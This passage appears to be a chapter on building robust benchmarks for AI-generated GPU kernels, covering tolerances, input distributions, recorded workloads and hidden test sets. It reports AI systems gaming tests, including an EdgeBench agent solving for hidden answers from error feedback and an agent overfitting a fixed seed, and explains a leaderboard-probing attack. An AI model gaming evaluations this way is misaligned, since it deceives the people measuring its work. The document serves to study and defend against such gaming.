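The designer should start by stating the target distribution. Without one, nobody can say whether a program that handles only positive numbers is broken or well tuned, a question KernelBench's ReLU task left open. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI-written kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, publishes a specification for each operation that lists the permitted shapes, number formats and errors. A specification that is too narrow rewards programs that few people can use, but broadening it slows programs down by making them handle inputs that may never occur. Gao and colleagues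 dropped some requirements from Huawei's official definitions to keep the test on the core of each operation.

If one answer or one level of difficulty dominates the target distribution, the test set should contain equal numbers of each kind. Charton did this with GCDs, and the balanced graph distribution does it with lookaheads. The drawback is that the average score no longer predicts how often a program will be right in use. A tester who records the accuracy on each kind can recover that figure:

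accuracy in use = sum over all kinds of (share of inputs of that kind in use) × (accuracy on that kind)

A program that always answers 1 scores 1% on Charton's balanced set, which the formula converts to 61% for uniformly drawn pairs. Readers need both scores to judge a result. Balancing by difficulty also requires a way to produce difficult inputs, such as sampling random formulas near the peak or using the worst-case generators for contest problems.

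A test should also draw from several distributions and require a pass on each, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. GPT-5.5's ReLU program gives correct results on three of the four input versions used by Zhang and colleagues, so it would average 75%, but it fails under their rule, which requires a pass on every version. *KernelMutate* (2026) gives a less obvious example, a ReLU kernel that writes its results over its own input. The reference leaves the input intact, but a test with no negative numbers can't reveal the difference because ReLU leaves all other numbers unchanged.

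Gao and colleagues turn this into quotas. The 20 public test cases for each operation must include a small range such as −1 to 1, numbers at the limits of the format, and infinite or undefined values. No two cases may share a value range or a total size, and at least half must have rows of awkward length. Harsh inputs can magnify rounding errors until correct kernels fail. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) measures where this starts and discards any input on which the correct kernel fails.

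The tolerance must be larger than the rounding errors of correct programs and much smaller than the spread of correct outputs across inputs, both of which the tester can measure. Fixed tolerances often fall outside this range. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* reports that they are typically 10 to 1,000 times as large as a kernel's measured error. According to *Measuring the Checker*, the problem gets worse as an operation combines more numbers, which is how all-zero outputs passed KernelBench's softmax task.

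CANN Bench ties its tolerance to the number format. For single precision, the relative error must stay below about 0.012% on average and 0.12% at worst. A relative limit is too strict where large numbers cancel and leave a result near zero, so the checker counts the errors in those cases and allows up to twice as many as an ordinary processor makes at the same precision. These rules take work to set up, and some operations still need exceptions, which Gao and colleagues recommend capping at ten times the normal limit.

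### Redesigning a test of array sums

Consider again the task of adding up a million numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, with a relative tolerance of 0.1%. The constant 500,000 passes 92% of the time. Suppose the target distribution is arrays with numbers of either sign and of widely varying size. The tester can then draw a mean m and a scale s for each array, and compute each number as

x = s × (m + u), with a new u drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 each time

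The million values of u add up to about zero, with a standard deviation of 577, so

sum ≈ s × (1,000,000 × m, give or take 577)

When s = 1 and m is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the sum is spread almost evenly between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000. A constant answer passes only if the sum lies within 0.1% of it, a window at most about 2,000 wide. Its chance of passing is at most about 2,000 in 2,000,000, or 0.1%.

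Varying the scale lowers this further. Let s range from 0.01 to 100, with each factor of ten equally likely. The natural logarithm of s then covers a range of 9.21, of which the window takes up 0.002. Half of the sums also have the wrong sign, so the constant passes with probability

½ × 0.002 / 9.21 ≈ 0.00011

or about once in 9,000 arrays.

Returning a constant no longer works, but a program can still read half of the array and double the result. It passes 56% of the time, because its error has a standard deviation of 577 × s while the tolerance is about 1,000 × s × |m|. KernelBench has had this problem. Its mean squared error task, which averages over about a billion numbers, already multiplied its inputs by a random scale, but *Validation Vulnerability in MSELoss*, a bug report, describes a faulty kernel that processed only a fraction of the numbers and still passed. METR's fix, which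 randomizes the variance, has the same weakness.

Setting m to zero fixes this. The sum is then only the random remainder, and the unread numbers contribute as much to it as the ones the program reads. Some of these sums will be so close to zero that correct programs would fail a relative tolerance. The tester can instead allow an error of 0.1% of the sum's spread, which is 0.577 × s. In single precision, even a program that adds the numbers one at a time should have a rounding error of only about 0.01 × s.

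The table gives the chance that each program passes on one array:

| Program | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Random mean and scale | Mean zero, random scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the best constant | 92% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| Reads 1% and multiplies by 100 | 14% | 7% | 0.01% |
| Reads half and doubles | 92% | 56% | 0.08% |
| Skips the last tenth and scales up | always | 85% | 0.24% |
| Skips one number | always | 99.9% | 58% |

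This is a small mutation analysis, which rates a test by how many planted faults it catches. *Measuring the Checker* does the same for kernel benchmarks on a larger scale.

The strict tolerance would not work on the arrays with a random mean. Their running totals reach hundreds of thousands of times s, and rounding alone could make a correct program that adds the numbers one at a time wrong by several times s. The tester should still keep some of these arrays, because a program might handle large totals badly.

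Some shortcuts remain. The program that skips one number would pass a test of 20 zero-mean arrays only about once in 60,000 attempts, but it could easily pass a test of two or three. Another program could read the first few thousand numbers and continue only if their average is close to zero. It would be right on every zero-mean array and on many other arrays, where it would do half the work or less. Timing submissions on zero-mean arrays removes this advantage. A program could also round every number to 16 bits before adding. It would pass, with an error of about 0.1 × s, but it would save little time because it would still have to read the whole array.

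Gao and colleagues also use prime array lengths such as 1,000,003, which don't divide evenly into blocks. A program that handles only full blocks of 256 would drop the last 67 numbers. It would pass on nearly every array with a random mean but on only about 10% of the zero-mean ones.

### Recorded inputs

The main alternative to random inputs is to record inputs from real use. Database research has compared the two. A query often combines several tables through operations called joins, and the database chooses their order by estimating how many rows each step will produce. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, assumes that all values are about equally common, apart from the most frequent ones. It also assumes that conditions are independent, so it multiplies the shares of rows that meet each one. If 10% of the cars in a table are Hondas and 2% are Accords, it estimates that 0.2% are Honda Accords.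 The correct figure is 2%, because every Accord is a Honda.

The standard TPC-H benchmark can't expose this error because its generated data are close to uniform and independent. For instance, each order contains one to seven items, with equal probability. In *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?*, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2015) instead built a benchmark from the Internet Movie Database, with 21 tables and 113 queries averaging eight joins each. Its data contain many correlations between tables. For example, actors born in Paris tend to appear in French films.

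PostgreSQL's estimates were good on three of the larger TPC-H queries and far off on four of the film queries. The researchers chose these seven queries, but the results for the whole film benchmark are just as bad. PostgreSQL's estimates were off by a factor of ten or more in 16% of cases for one join, 32% for two and 52% for three. All five database systems in the study were routinely off by a factor of 1,000 or more.

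These errors slowed queries less than one might expect. With PostgreSQL's estimates, about 5% of the queries took more than 100 times as long as they did with the true row counts. The researchers then disabled one risky join method and let PostgreSQL resize a data structure while running a query. After that, fewer than 4% of the queries took more than twice as long. The share rose to 40% when they added more indexes, which speed up lookups but give PostgreSQL more ways to choose badly. TPC-H therefore hid a weakness, but the size of the estimation errors alone doesn't show how much it matters to users.

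Xing, Zhai and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to GPU kernels in *FlashInfer-Bench*. They ran language models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B in SGLang, a program for serving models, and fed them prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They recorded the resulting kernel calls and removed near-duplicates, which left 2,474 workloads for 79 kernels. A workload fixes the shapes of the inputs, such as the number of requests a kernel handles at once.

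Most of the values in these inputs can still be random. Xing and colleagues store recorded values only where they affect a kernel's speed or correctness, as in kernels that pick a model's next word from a list of probabilities, and generate random ones elsewhere to save space. The inputs keep their realistic shapes, but the random values can still let the older shortcuts pass, because a kernel that averages them has the same predictable output as before. The benchmark also requires only a set share of a low-precision kernel's outputs, such as 95%, to be within tolerance. As the paper describes the rule, the remaining outputs must be finite, but their error has no limit.

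Recorded inputs have drawbacks too. There are often few of them. FlashInfer-Bench has only 19 workloads for its mixture-of-experts kernel, which routes each word through a few parts of a large model, and a program could easily hard-code 19 cases. Recorded inputs also reflect the conditions of the recording, which for FlashInfer-Bench were one collection of prompts and one serving program's default settings. Removing duplicates distorts the inputs further, since a rare workload can then count as much as a common one.

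A fixed set of real data can also mislead a field. The retrospective *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025) warns that learned query optimizers may overfit the film benchmark, which is small and can't grow the way generated data can. One of the benchmark's best-known findings was that databases increasingly underestimate row counts as queries get more joins. On SQLStorm, a newer benchmark whose queries come from a language model, they overestimate instead. The original finding may therefore partly reflect how the researchers wrote the film benchmark's 113 queries.

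### When fitting the distribution is the point

Tuning a program to its inputs is good engineering if users will supply the same kind of input. For example, reading half of an array is a sensible way to estimate its total when its numbers are known to be positive and random and an error of 0.1% is acceptable.

Koganti, Mishra and colleagues (2026) made this specialization the goal in *Distribution-Aware Programming*. They built 21 distributions of optimization problems, three for each of seven problem types, and gave each distribution a hidden structure. An AI agent saw 64 example problems from one distribution, without their solutions or the rule that generated them. It guessed what the examples had in common, wrote a solver that used this, and refined the solver on 32 more problems. The finished solver is an ordinary program that runs without the AI model.

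On 500 new problems from each distribution, the solvers averaged 0.971 in quality, where 1 is the best possible, and ran on average 345 times as fast as Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. For one type of travelling-salesman map, the agent found a recurring layout and replaced most of the search with little more than sorting the cities.

The researchers also prove that, given enough examples, a learned solver's expected running time approaches the best achievable by someone who knew the distribution. But the proof guarantees nothing at the scale of the experiments, because even for programs of at most 1,000 characters, its margin of error exceeds the longest possible running time until there are about 2,800 examples. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments, where the researchers built structure that the agent could find into the distributions.

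A test on problems from PACE, a programming competition, is more independent. The task was to choose as few nodes of a network as possible so that every other node is linked to a chosen one. The agent's solver took 2.89 seconds on average, while the competition's solvers took 75 to 125 times as long and found sets about 3% smaller. That ratio overstates the agent's speed advantage, because some of the competition's solvers keep improving their answer until time runs out. When the researchers stopped three of them early, none matched the agent's solver after 10 seconds and all three beat it after 30. Those three therefore need between about 3.5 and 10 times as long as the agent's solver to reach the same quality.

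Koganti and colleagues test their solvers on the distribution they assume in deployment. Unlike the speedup of GPT-5.5's ReLU program, their scores measure something useful as long as that assumption holds. They acknowledge that the solvers may get worse if the distribution shifts. Writing a solver also takes resources up front, which is worthwhile only if it is used on many similar problems. Because scores depend on the distribution, a benchmark of specialized programs should name the distribution next to the score, and its users should repeat the test when their inputs change.

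### Hidden tests and what feedback reveals

Keeping some inputs hidden prevents a program from storing their answers. CANN Bench has 20 public cases for each of its 53 operations, which developers can use to improve their kernels, and 80 hidden ones that stay on the scoring server. Gao and colleagues don't publish the hidden cases because doing so would only enlarge the public set. Huawei had not yet opened the leaderboard when the paper appeared, so the arrangement was still untested.

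The leaderboard will combine the public and hidden cases into one score, which weakens the protection the hidden cases provide. A kernel earns 20 points out of 100 for compiling and up to 80 for correctness and speed on the cases. If all 100 cases count equally, a kernel that matches the standard speed on the public cases and fails every hidden one gets 31 points, compared with 75 for one that passes every case at that speed. Reporting the hidden score separately would make such a failure obvious.

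The hidden cases follow the same rules as the public ones. This is fair to developers, but a shortcut that works on every input those rules produce will pass both sets, as some of Claude Code's partial solutions to contest problems did.

Hidden tests also lose their value with use, because every reported score reveals something about them. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) adapts an attack by Blum and Hardt that needs no skill at the task. Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions. Someone submits 100 sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each remaining set is right slightly more often than chance on these questions, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined answers score about 72%, or about 97% with 1,000 random submissions, although the same procedure gets only 50%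 on new questions.

The ARC Prize, a visual puzzle competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The organizers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. The voting attack would not work there because random answers to such puzzles are almost never right, but competitors can still keep any changes that happen to raise their score.

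More detailed feedback makes the attack easier. *EdgeBench* (2026) describes an AI agent that had to predict a set of hidden numbers and received the size of its error on each one. If a guess of 0 is off by 3.2, the answer must be 3.2 or −3.2, and one more guess shows which. The agent treated the errors as equations and worked out the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. In another task, the judge always used the same random seed to simulate a walking robot. One agent's program scored 301.5 on that seed but averaged about 12 over 100 other runs.

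Gallego measures this leakage in bits. A reply of "pass" or "fail" reveals at most one bit, while a score with 1,000 possible values reveals up to about ten. Twenty submissions therefore leak at most 20 bits with pass/fail replies and about 200 with scores. The tester can limit the total by rounding scores, reporting one overall result or capping the number of submissions. EdgeBench combines limits of this kind with hidden seeds. Such limits can also make it harder for honest developers to fix bugs, since they may learn only that their program failed.

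Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, deals with this by splitting the test data. Competitors see their score on one part during the competition and their score on the other part only at the end. The gap between two such scores can be large. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that in a 2025 contest for AI agents that manage industrial equipment, three submissions with high public scores lost 9, 18 and 26 points on hidden scenarios. The 9-point loss may be due to chance. The best public score was 72.73%, or 8 out of 11, which suggests that there were only 11 public scenarios, so a single scenario would be worth about 9 points.

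Every hidden set eventually becomes less useful, so the tester has to replace it from time to time. Random inputs are easier to replace than recorded ones, because a generator can produce a new set in minutes, while new recordings have to be collected and cleaned. CANN Bench can even draw new inputs during a test. An optional second trial, off by default, generates a fresh batch, shifts every floating-point number by 0.01 and runs the kernel again, which catches a program that stored its first output.
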